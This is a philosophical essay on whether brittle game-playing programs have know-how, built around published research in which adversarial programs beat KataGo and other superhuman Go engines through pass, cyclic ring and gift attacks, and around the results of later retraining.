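# Do brittle game-playing programs know how to play? Luck, reliability and know-how

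## Background: knowing how, lucky knowledge and how a Go program chooses its moves

Go is a board game for two players, and since about 2017 computer programs have played it better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program open to the public. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, yet it plays Go so badly that most amateurs can beat it. It wins by steering KataGo into one peculiar kind of position, in which KataGo loses a large ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts have since used the same trick, called the cyclic attack, without a computer's help. Whether KataGo knows how to play Go depends partly on what knowing how is, and partly on whether know-how can survive a certain kind of luck.

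### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers call knowledge of a fact, such as that Turin is in Italy, knowledge-that or propositional knowledge. They call knowing how to do something, such as swim, know-how, and it is far from obvious that the two are the same sort of thing. Ryle (1949) gave the distinction its modern form in *The Concept of Mind*. He noted that people forget how to tie a reef knot much as they forget the German for "knife". But we don't speak of believing or opining *how*, and while we can ask for someone's grounds for a proposition, it makes no sense to ask for the grounds of their skill at cards.

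One of his examples is a boy learning chess. Before the boy has heard of any rules he may move a knight correctly by accident, and this shows nothing. Later he gets the rules by heart and goes over them as he plays. Later still he simply makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent cheats, and by then he may have lost the power to state the rules at all. Ryle counts him as knowing how to play so long as he "normally" does these things, whereas a boy who could only recite the rules would not know how. (The standard is a low one, since a poor player meets it as well as a master. Ryle also holds that people who know how to do a thing tend to do it well.)

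Ryle concluded from such cases that knowing how to do something rests on an ability or disposition, not on knowing facts. This view is now called anti-intellectualism. In *Knowing How*, Cath (2019) divides the traditional version into a negative claim, that know-how is not a kind of knowledge-that, and a positive claim, that it is some kind of ability or complex disposition. A philosopher could accept the negative claim without the positive one.

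Intellectualism is the opposing view, that knowing how to do something is, or rests on, knowing a fact about a way to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived it in 2001, and *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes their conclusion that know-how is "simply a species of knowledge-that". Pavese explains in *Skill in Epistemology II* that, on this view, a woman knows how to swim when she knows, of some way of swimming, that she herself could swim that way.

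Ryle's main argument against intellectualism is a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always required first considering a suitable proposition, such as a maxim of chess strategy. People can consider propositions well or badly, since a player may call the wrong maxim to mind or misapply the right one. To consider the maxim intelligently, the player would need a prior act of considering, and so on without end, and so could never move a piece. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks know-how works by silent recitation, but intellectualists need not think that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives Carl Ginet's reply that people who turn a doorknob to leave a room act on their knowledge that turning it opens the door, without putting the proposition to themselves. If knowledge of facts can guide action in that way, the regress does not start. So neither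 Ryle's followers nor intellectualists can deny that a Go program knows how to play merely because nothing in it recites maxims.

A learner at the poolside is a harder case for intellectualists. An instructor points to a swimmer and says, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner believes her, and so knows the fact that intellectualism seems to require, but still cannot swim. Intellectualists usually answer that know-how requires grasping a way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", as something to carry out, whereas the learner knows it only by sight. Some critics, including John Koethe, suspect that this notion presupposes the know-how it was supposed to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavese answers by modelling practical representations on computer programs. On this account, a practical representation breaks a task down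 into elementary operations that the system can already execute, so whoever has the representation is able to perform the task.

On that version, the two camps are closer than their names suggest. Pavese reports that all sides agree that knowing how to do something requires the ability to do it intentionally. Ability alone is not enough. Someone might be able to make arm movements that happen to spell out Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore, yet not know how to perform the poem in semaphore because they cannot recognise the movements as the "Elegy". But if ability is necessary, a failure that showed the ability was missing would count against know-how whichever camp is right.

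### The stopped clock

The problem of luck comes from discussions of factual knowledge. *Knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) describes a puzzle that Bertrand Russell published in 1948. Someone looks at a clock that reads 9:12 and correctly believes that it is 9:12. However, the clock stopped some time ago, and the person happened to look when the time it showed was correct. The belief is true, and it is justified because clocks are generally reliable and nothing about this one looks wrong. Yet hardly anyone would say that the person knows what time it is.

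This is a Gettier case, an example in which a belief is true and justified but depends too much on luck to be knowledge. Edmund Gettier published two such cases in 1963, fifteen years after Russell. Until then, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, most epistemologists had held that knowledge is simply justified true belief. The luck in these cases is called epistemic luck, which is luck in being right that keeps a true belief from being knowledge.

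The qualification matters because luck is often compatible with knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank teller who glances up during a robbery at the one moment when the robber's mask has slipped, and recognises the president of the bank. She was lucky to get her evidence, but given that evidence it is no accident that she is right, and she knows who robbed the bank. In the stopped clock case, by contrast, it is a coincidence that the belief is true, given the person's evidence.

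Many epistemologists explain the difference by a condition they call safety. A success is safe if the same method would not easily have failed. To test whether a belief is safe, we hold the method fixed and consider nearby possibilities, meaning ways things could easily have gone. If the person had looked at the stopped clock at 9:10 or 9:15, the same method would have produced a false belief, so the true belief at 9:12 was unsafe. With a working clock, the person would have formed a true belief at those times too.

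The condition has a strong and a weak version. A belief is strongly safe if it is true in *all* the closest possibilities in which the person holds it, and weakly safe if it is true in the overwhelming majority of nearby ones. Suppose a player almost never fails in ordinary games but nearly always fails in one kind of position. Whether it meets the condition will depend largely on which version we require and which possibilities we count as near.

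It also matters that the definition applies to a method rather than a single belief. *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety* uses another clock case against safety analyses of knowledge. Suppose a clock runs backwards and happens to show the right time, 9:12, when someone looks at it. A minute later it would have shown 9:11, and the person would have formed a different belief, which would have been false. The particular belief "it is 9:12" could not easily have been false, yet it does not look like knowledge. That way of telling the time, however, could easily have led to error.

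Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge of facts always requires safety. In *Knowledge Under Threat*, Bogardus argues that three earlier counterexamples to this requirement fail because each confuses a person's being at risk just before forming a belief with the belief's being formed unsafely. He then offers a new counterexample. Philosophers disagree even more about whether know-how requires safety, and about whether there are Gettier cases for know-how at all.

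### The game

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19 lines. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the open, three at the edge and two in a corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes all its stones off the board.

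Much of the game depends on which groups the opponent can capture. Suppose a white group encloses a single empty point, which players call an eye. Black can fill every liberty outside the group and then play inside the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the whole group. If the group encloses two separate eyes, Black cannot capture it. A black stone played in either eye has no liberty of its own, and it captures nothing because White still has the other eye as a liberty. The rules either forbid such a move or remove the stone immediately, so Black can never fill both eyes.

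A group is alive if its owner can keep it on the board even when the opponent moves first, and dead if the opponent can capture it whatever the owner does. A group usually lives by making two eyes. A group without them may still survive if its owner captures some of the surrounding stones first, so the outcome can depend on a race in which both players have to count liberties correctly.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring used here, each player gets a point for every stone on the board and for every empty point surrounded only by that player's stones, and White usually receives a few points for moving second. Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules, a version for computers that KataGo's developers used to train it, leave out this step and treat every stone still on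 the board as alive. White can therefore lose the empty points around a single dead black stone in White's territory unless White captures it before the game ends.

### How the program picks a move

KataGo follows the design of DeepMind's program AlphaZero. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from that position. A program could stop there and play the move with the highest probability. Wang and colleagues estimated that the KataGo network they attacked, playing this way, was about as strong as one of the hundred best players in Europe.

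Normally the program searches as well, by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of moves until it comes to a position that it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, the program adds it to a growing tree of possible continuations, and the new estimate of winning updates the averages for all the moves that led there. Then the program starts again from the top. At each fork it follows the move *m* with the highest value of

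Q(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m)).

Here Q(m) is the average estimated chance of winning found so far after move m, P(m) is the policy head's probability for m, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n(m) is the number of times it has tried m, and c is a constant. This is AlphaZero's formula in outline. The second term directs the search first to moves the network favours. It shrinks as the search tries those moves, so the choice gradually depends more on the search results and less on the network's initial probabilities. In a short search, a move to which the network gives a very low probability may not be tried at all. When the search budget runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

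A program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before each move, and more visits mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits, and that it far surpassed them with ten million.

The network gets its judgement from self-play. Training begins with random weights, and the program plays games against itself, using search for both sides. Training then adjusts the policy head to imitate the outcome of the search, and the value head to predict who won. Since search improves on the network's first guess, the network always has something better than its own guess to imitate, and the next round of games starts from a higher level. Training the latest KataGo networks that Wang and colleagues describe took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single high-end graphics processor.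 The weights stay fixed after training, so a program that has just lost a game starts the next one with exactly the same network.

From here on, a policy is a rule that selects a move in each position, and the policy head is only one part of it. KataGo's network without search is one policy, and the same network with 4,096 visits is another, stronger one. A policy is brittle if it succeeds in ordinary play but fails systematically in some legal situations that weaker players handle. The comparison with weaker players matters because no program can play Go perfectly. Every policy goes wrong somewhere, so being beatable is not enough to make a player brittle. When a program wins a game, its policy is the method, and the win is safe if that policy would not easily have lost.

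Asking whether a brittle policy amounts to know-how assumes that a program can know how to do anything. Ryle gives a reason to doubt this. He says we do not call a well-regulated clock or a well-drilled circus seal intelligent, even though the clock keeps good time and the seal performs its tricks flawlessly, because intelligence consists in applying standards and not merely in meeting them. An intellectualist will also ask which fact the program knows. But these doubts would apply equally to a Go program that had no weakness and never lost, so they don't help us decide what difference brittleness makes. It is therefore best to ask whether KataGo knows how to play Go on the assumption that a flawless program would.

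## How a weak strategy beats the strongest Go programs

Wang and colleagues wanted a program that beats KataGo without being good at Go. To distinguish such a program from a stronger player, they looked for a circle of results in which the new program beats KataGo, KataGo beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the new program. If the new program won only because it was stronger than KataGo, players who lose to KataGo should lose to it too.

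Their main target was a network they call Latest, the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. Its file name is b40c256-s11840935168, according to *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors worked.

### Training against one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a new program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, rather than against itself. They trained it only on positions in which it was the adversary's turn, since learning from the victim's moves would have taught it to imitate the victim. The adversary could submit any position to the victim's network and receive the output, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but it had no access to the weights. During games it could only place stones and pass, like any other player.

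The most important change was to the search. When a normal program looks ahead, it uses its own network to predict both players' moves. The adversary's search used its own network for its own turns, but for the victim's turns it drew a move from the victim's policy head. This changes which moves come out as good. A trap that any competent opponent would avoid is a wasted move in an ordinary search. If the victim's network gives a high probability to the reply that falls into the trap, however, the adversary's search will rate the same move highly. (This model is exact only for a victim that plays without search. It underestimates a victim that searches.)

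The adversary started with random weights and a much smaller network than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. Such a program loses practically every game to KataGo at first, and it learns little if it never wins. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against older, weaker versions of KataGo, and moved on to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half of its games. In the longer of their two training runs, after reaching Latest, they increased the victim's search in steps up to 131,072 visits. By then the adversary had to win three quarters of its games before each increase.

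### The pass attack

The shorter run produced an adversary that secures one corner of the board and lets KataGo have almost everything else, but leaves a few weak stones scattered in KataGo's area. Then it passes. KataGo could easily capture most of those stones, but it passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, KataGo gets no points for the empty area around the stray stones, so the adversary wins with its corner.

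Playing with 600 visits, this adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against Latest without search. Training it took about 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move in each game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent, and it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

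Many Go players were unimpressed. A commenter in the online discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* pointed out that KataGo would have won these games under the rules that people use, and wrongly suggested that its developers had built it to play by those rules. KataGo receives the rules as part of its input, and Wang and colleagues had set it to play under a version of Tromp-Taylor that was at least as common in its training as any other ruleset. They had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass in a more human way. This version of Tromp-Taylor removes some dead stones before scoring, but only those inside territory that KataGo could hold even if it passed on every turn. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) adds that KataGo's safety from this attack under human rules is largely a lucky coincidence,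 because the program has no built-in notion of how humans play.

KataGo did make a mistake by the rules it was playing under, but by human standards it had a won position. It stopped playing a few moves too soon for a scoring convention that human players don't use. The pass attack alone would therefore be a weak reason to deny that KataGo knows how to play Go.

The attack also usually fails when KataGo searches even a little. With 8 visits, KataGo lost only 15 per cent of its games to the standard adversary. It lost 88 per cent when the adversary simulated its search exactly, but this figure fell to 8 per cent when KataGo had 16 visits. FAR AI's *Pass attack* explains that the researchers then patched KataGo so that their next adversary would not get stuck on the same trick. The patched KataGo may pass only when it has no legal moves outside territory that its opponent can never take. The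 adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

The patch hardly changed KataGo's general strength. Without search, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, and with 2,048 visits each it won 461. The patch did add a small fault in positions called seki, where two groups are in a stand-off and whoever moves first loses stones. The right move is to pass, but the patched program is forbidden to, so it plays there and loses its stones. The patch still blocked the original attack, so a second training run against the patched version had to produce a different one.

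### The cyclic attack in one game

The new adversary wins by capturing a large ring of stones. FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows the attack through one game. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, a setting at which it plays well above the level of any human, and a slightly earlier version of the adversary played White. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur ranked 6 dan, provided the commentary.

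White plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at over 90 per cent. Pelrine agrees up to a point, since a human in a high-level match would also have a large advantage here. At move 20 White begins to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edges, so Black takes the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo then has so many stones in the centre that it leaves White's moves there unanswered.

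At move 74, White starts to use the dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it slowly surrounds Black's stones in the upper left. Black's group there loops around and connects to itself, forming a ring around White's inner stones while White's outer stones close in on it. Until move 189, Black could still save the ring and win by a huge margin, but it plays none of the moves that would do so. After that, it has no defence. The game continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

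According to Pelrine, any human at KataGo's usual level would find the saving moves trivial, and even someone who had played for a few months might see them. This is one expert's judgement, and nobody tested beginners on the position. But it concerns a plain tactical matter, whether a surrounded group is running out of liberties, and other players can examine the public game record.

KataGo's own estimates give little warning that it is losing. In the games it loses, its estimated chance of winning is typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings wildly instead. In another game on the same page, against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, it was 91 per cent at move 248, below 1 per cent at move 250, above 99 per cent at move 254, below 1 per cent at move 266, 99 per cent at move 268 and below 1 per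 cent at move 272. The adversary captured White's ring on the next move. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

False confidence does practical harm here, because a player with a huge lead can use a move to make a group safe and still win, even if the move turns out to be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues found a possible example when they studied how the attack developed during training. At an intermediate stage, the adversary was beating later KataGo networks, playing without search, by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, while its win rate against a very early and much weaker network was falling. The early network seems to have made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. Wang and colleagues don't think it judged these positions any better than the later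 networks did.

### How often the attack works

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary against both versions of Latest, always giving the adversary 600 visits per move.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Original | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
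| Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Original | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Original | 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The results for the original version rule out the patch as the source of the weakness. The last two figures are less exact than the others. With 36 wins in 50 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 83 per cent. To finish those games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also ran KataGo's search on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make a program somewhat weaker than the same number of visits on one thread. Even so, KataGo lost most games while searching far more than anyone does in practice. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home equipment.

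Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train Latest. This was far more than the pass attack needed, although much of it was used to run the victim's deep searches. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent, already won 94 per cent of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

More search does help KataGo. The researchers took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits, and Pelrine picked the last position in each from which it could still have won. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten. But the adversary in these games had trained only against shallow search. The finished adversary set its traps further ahead. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to escape came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers also took five positions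 from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. Given a billion visits in each position, it still chose a losing move in all five.

Wang and colleagues also tried several simple strategies, including random moves, moves around the edge of the board and copying the opponent's moves in mirror image. Playing along the edge won 45 per cent of games as White against the original KataGo without search. None of the strategies worked well once KataGo had 4 visits, or at all against the patched version. KataGo can therefore handle many kinds of strange play, and its failure is much more specific than a general inability to deal with the unfamiliar.

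In each of the ten KataGo wins that Pelrine examined, the adversary had set up a ring or something very close to one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but failed to, so at least some of the wins depended on its blunders. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that a player with a big lead might make anyway to finish the game. These wins are therefore poor evidence that KataGo had recognised the danger.

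### Other programs and human players

To test whether the failure was an accident of one network's training, Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo, which had 80,000. Wang adds in an online comment that these wins also came from the cyclic attack.

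These rates are low, and on their own they would not show that either program is brittle in the way KataGo is. But they are more impressive than they look, because the best human players would struggle to win even 1 per cent of games against such programs, as Gleave and colleagues point out. The adversary was also still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so it was planning for the wrong opponent throughout.

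Pelrine studied the adversary's games, worked out the method and used it himself without computer assistance. He first sets up a small group and gets the program to surround it, which creates the ring. He then surrounds the ring from outside and makes the capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

FAR AI's *Human games* lists Pelrine's results. On KGS, an online Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available to play there. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points left to win. JBXKata005 was a customised version of KataGo run by somebody outside the research team, though press reports such as Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* called it simply KataGo. Pelrine also beat a newer KataGo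 network, b18c384nbt-uec, and Leela Zero, each with 100,000 visits per move. In a separate series against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games.

In his most striking win, he beat JBXKata005 after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Handicap stones are extra stones that the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional who received nine would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer.

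Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These human wins show that the weakness covers a whole class of positions, because a person can explain the plan, adapt it to different positions and use it against several programs. An adversary with access to KataGo's network, by contrast, might have been exploiting an exact sequence of moves that nobody would play by chance. The vulnerable positions are very rare in ordinary games, which is presumably why KataGo's many users had not come across the problem in years of play.

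### Who beats whom

In the circle that Wang and colleagues were looking for, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. A relation like "is taller than" is transitive, meaning that if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Winning at Go is usually close to transitive, but it is not among these players.

The evidence that amateurs beat the adversary is good. Tony Wang, who describes himself as a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points both times. The researchers then let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games the adversary used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which may have weakened it.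 The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have made much difference, since the adversary often does badly even against other versions of KataGo.

For the claim that KataGo beats professionals, Wang and colleagues relied mainly on an indirect argument. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo through a series of matches between programs, and used Elo ratings to estimate how KataGo would do against people. In the Elo system each player has a single number, and a player rated R₁ should score, against a player rated R₂, an average of

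1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

points per game, counting a win as one point. They arrived at a rating of about 4,500 for KataGo with 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. But a system with one number per player has no room for circles, as the researchers acknowledge when they say that their estimate assumes transitivity. By the same formula, a win rate of 97.3 per cent would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo with 4,096 visits. It would therefore have a rating of more than 5,100 and should lose to the human champion less than once in a thousand games. In reality it loses to beginners.

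The estimate of KataGo's strength may still be accurate among players who play ordinary Go. A match in Seoul in July 2026 gives more direct evidence. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He told reporters beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game and won the next two. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*), and even after winning, Shin would not claim that he could beat it consistently with two stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

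Shin's plan was to play solid Go, avoid fights and protect his 18 points. The world's best player, relying on ordinary skill, needed two extra stones to compete with KataGo, while Pelrine, an amateur who knew about the ring, could give a KataGo program nine and still win. The comparison is rough because the two men faced different versions under different conditions. KataGo's developers had also begun adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, although FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* records heavy losses by a network from a year later. Even allowing for these differences, general playing strength cannot explain the eleven-stone gap, because Shin is the stronger player.

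## Why the programs fail and what retraining changed

A strong program that loses to one trick may never have met that kind of position in training. Or it may lack a concept that the game requires, and rely on a substitute that gives the right answer in most positions. For the cyclic attack, that concept would be a group's liberties. Practice on the missing positions should fix the first problem, but a program without the concept could practise on many ring-shaped groups and still fail on the next one. Researchers have looked for the cause by examining KataGo's network and by retraining it.

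### A count that fails on rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a 2023 comment on the online forum LessWrong, signed "polytope". His explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in a long series of layers. In each layer, every point receives information only from the points immediately around it. Information about a liberty ten points away therefore needs about ten layers to arrive, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

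Such a network could learn to count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own, and the stone to its east reports three. It then reports four to the stone on its west, while other totals travel in the opposite direction. Written as a formula, the total that stone t reports to a neighbouring stone s is

R(t, s) = e(t) + Σ R(u, t),

where e(t) is the number of empty points next to t, and the sum covers every neighbour u of t in the same group except s. Stone s adds the reports of all its neighbours to its own empty points, which gives the count for the whole group. (Wu's version also has a correction for empty points that the group touches from several sides.)

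The rule works if the group branches like a tree, because every chain of reports then starts at an end stone. A ring has no end stones, so a total can travel all the way round and add the same liberties again. After two laps of a ring with four liberties, the total is eight. The correct count is the number of *different* empty points next to the group. To compute it, the network would need to track which stones it had already counted, which Wu expects to take more of its capacity and be harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such shapes come up constantly.

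A program gains little in self-play from learning the harder method. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1 per cent of natural games, not counting rings that are safe for some other reason. In top professional play, he says, a notable case comes up only every few years. The percentage is an expert's guess, but it is consistent with how long the weakness went unnoticed.

The explanation would also account for KataGo's false confidence in the games it loses, because a player who counts the same liberties two or three times will think a ring is much safer than it is.

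Another commenter doubted that Wu's explanation was complete, since KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties in its interior. Wu answered that this supports his explanation, because KataGo fails specifically when a large ring is present. He had edited many of the positions that KataGo misjudged so that the outer group still enclosed the inner stones but no longer linked back to itself, and the misjudgement disappeared. It did not matter whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the stones within it. He also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did.

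Wu's edits are good evidence that a closed ring triggers the error. They are weaker evidence that the network passes running totals, since some other faulty way of judging rings could give the same results. Wu claims only to be more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea that the main causes are the convolutional design and the shortage of examples.

### Ring and near-ring positions inside the network

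Wang and colleagues looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. They prepared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one without. They broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or by moving one stone by one point. These changes did not affect the best move or which player was ahead, and they changed the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently.

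The activations differed most clearly at layer 26 of about 40. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In two of these channels the numbers differed across the entire board, although the positions differed in only one place. The same two channels stood out in a position the researchers had constructed, in one from a real game, and more faintly in one where the ring was in no danger. When the researchers made an equally small change to a position whose ring was already broken, the two channels showed nothing unusual, so a small change alone does not produce the effect.

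The researchers also compared nine versions of the network on a single ring position. The two most recent, which had trained on rings, were much like the older versions in the early layers but differed markedly from about layer 21. At layer 26, the same two channels stood out again. Since the differences begin before layer 26, Wang and colleagues warn that these channels may reflect the error without being its source. They did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, which would have been a better test of cause.

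The activations confirm, by a separate method, that the error depends on the ring being closed. They do not show whether the network represents rings at all. It may recognise rings and draw the wrong conclusion from them, but an inflated liberty count would also change when somebody broke the ring.

### Training on ring positions

If the network had too few examples, more examples should help. From mid-December 2022, Wu had KataGo start about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from ring positions he had chosen by hand. Many showed the same group with different numbers of liberties, so that the network would have to learn the difference. He added more cases as Go players found them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. He reported that within two months KataGo's predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions, although some cases seemed harder to learn.

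The original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against a KataGo network from May 2023 when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo had 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the newer networks, and its win rate against the May 2023 network rose to 47 per cent with KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but the ring was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. Against the 2022 network that it originally trained to beat, however, its win rate fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

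*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this work with later networks and two further defences. By December 2023, KataGo had trained on rings for a year and never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues refitted the attack again and report that this raised its win rate from 0 back to 92 per cent. They don't give a visit count for that figure, but the search was presumably fairly shallow, because the rate was lower when KataGo searched more deeply. In February 2024, Wu added positions from their new attacks to KataGo's training. The refitted adversary's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits then fell from 65 per cent to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, and it beat the network of May 2024.

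| KataGo network | Newly refitted adversary's wins, KataGo at 4,096 visits | The same, with deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |

Each row has a different adversary, so the rising figures do not mean that practice made KataGo worse. The last adversary also did better than the December one against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35 per cent of its games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December adversary had found a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. The figures do show that a small amount of training on ring positions, continued for well over a year, did not give KataGo a reliable way of judging rings in general. None of the three adversaries used more than about 13 per cent of the computing that went into its victim.

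Pelrine also tried the new attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The narrow version took him more than 20 attempts with KataGo at 512 visits. The larger ring worked on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### A second weakness

Tseng and colleagues found another way to beat the December 2023 network that does not involve a ring. They call it the gift attack, because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose KataGo has one stone inside the adversary's area and adds a second beside it. The adversary captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but this would leave the board as it was before the gift, so superko forbids it. While KataGo can't recapture, the adversary completes a second eye, which brings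 its dead group back to life.

The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network's input includes a map of the moves they forbid. Even without the rule, according to Tseng and colleagues, giving up the stones would gain KataGo nothing. FAR AI describes a game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98 per cent by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm. It kept making such offers until one, at move 344, brought a large dead group to life. At move 366 it made the same mistake on the other side of the board and lost its lead.

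This adversary won 91 per cent of its games against KataGo with 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Its success dropped sharply once KataGo had more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack against KataGo without search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. He suspects that the attack needs KataGo to search deep enough for the gift to look worthwhile, but not deep enough to reach the disaster a few moves later. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of this research, similarly suggested that the attack delays the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee.

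Wu's account of rings does not explain why the gift attack works. The failure may well be an ordinary gap in the training. After Wu added examples of it, the same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. However, Tseng and colleagues do not report refitting the gift attack to that network, and refitting revived the ring attack each time.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

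Perhaps Wu's hand-picked positions were too few or too similar. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process and made it far more intensive. They started from the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they first trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18 per cent against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When KataGo's results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary until it found a way to beat KataGo or the round's computing budget ran out. They ran nine rounds, finishing in January 2024.

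An attack that does not change takes relatively little computing to stop. In each round, KataGo with 256 visits soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against that round's adversary, though it rarely reached 100 per cent. Over all nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 days of computing on a single graphics processor, while training the adversaries took 5,114.

Given at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one. Its training data still included games from every earlier round, which probably helped. KataGo therefore avoided a cycle that another commenter had imagined in the discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis. In that cycle, a convolutional network would learn to defend against rings in one corner, forget this when the adversary moved to the next corner, and go round the board for ever. So forgetting cannot explain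 why new attacks continued to work.

The attacks continued to work. The last adversary won 59 per cent of its games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 42 per cent at 65,536. To test the final version against an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues retrained an early form of the original adversary, from before it had discovered the ring. It used about 5 per cent as much computing as its victim and won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits. It had found its own ring attack, in which KataGo protects a link between two parts of its ring by filling one of the ring's last liberties.

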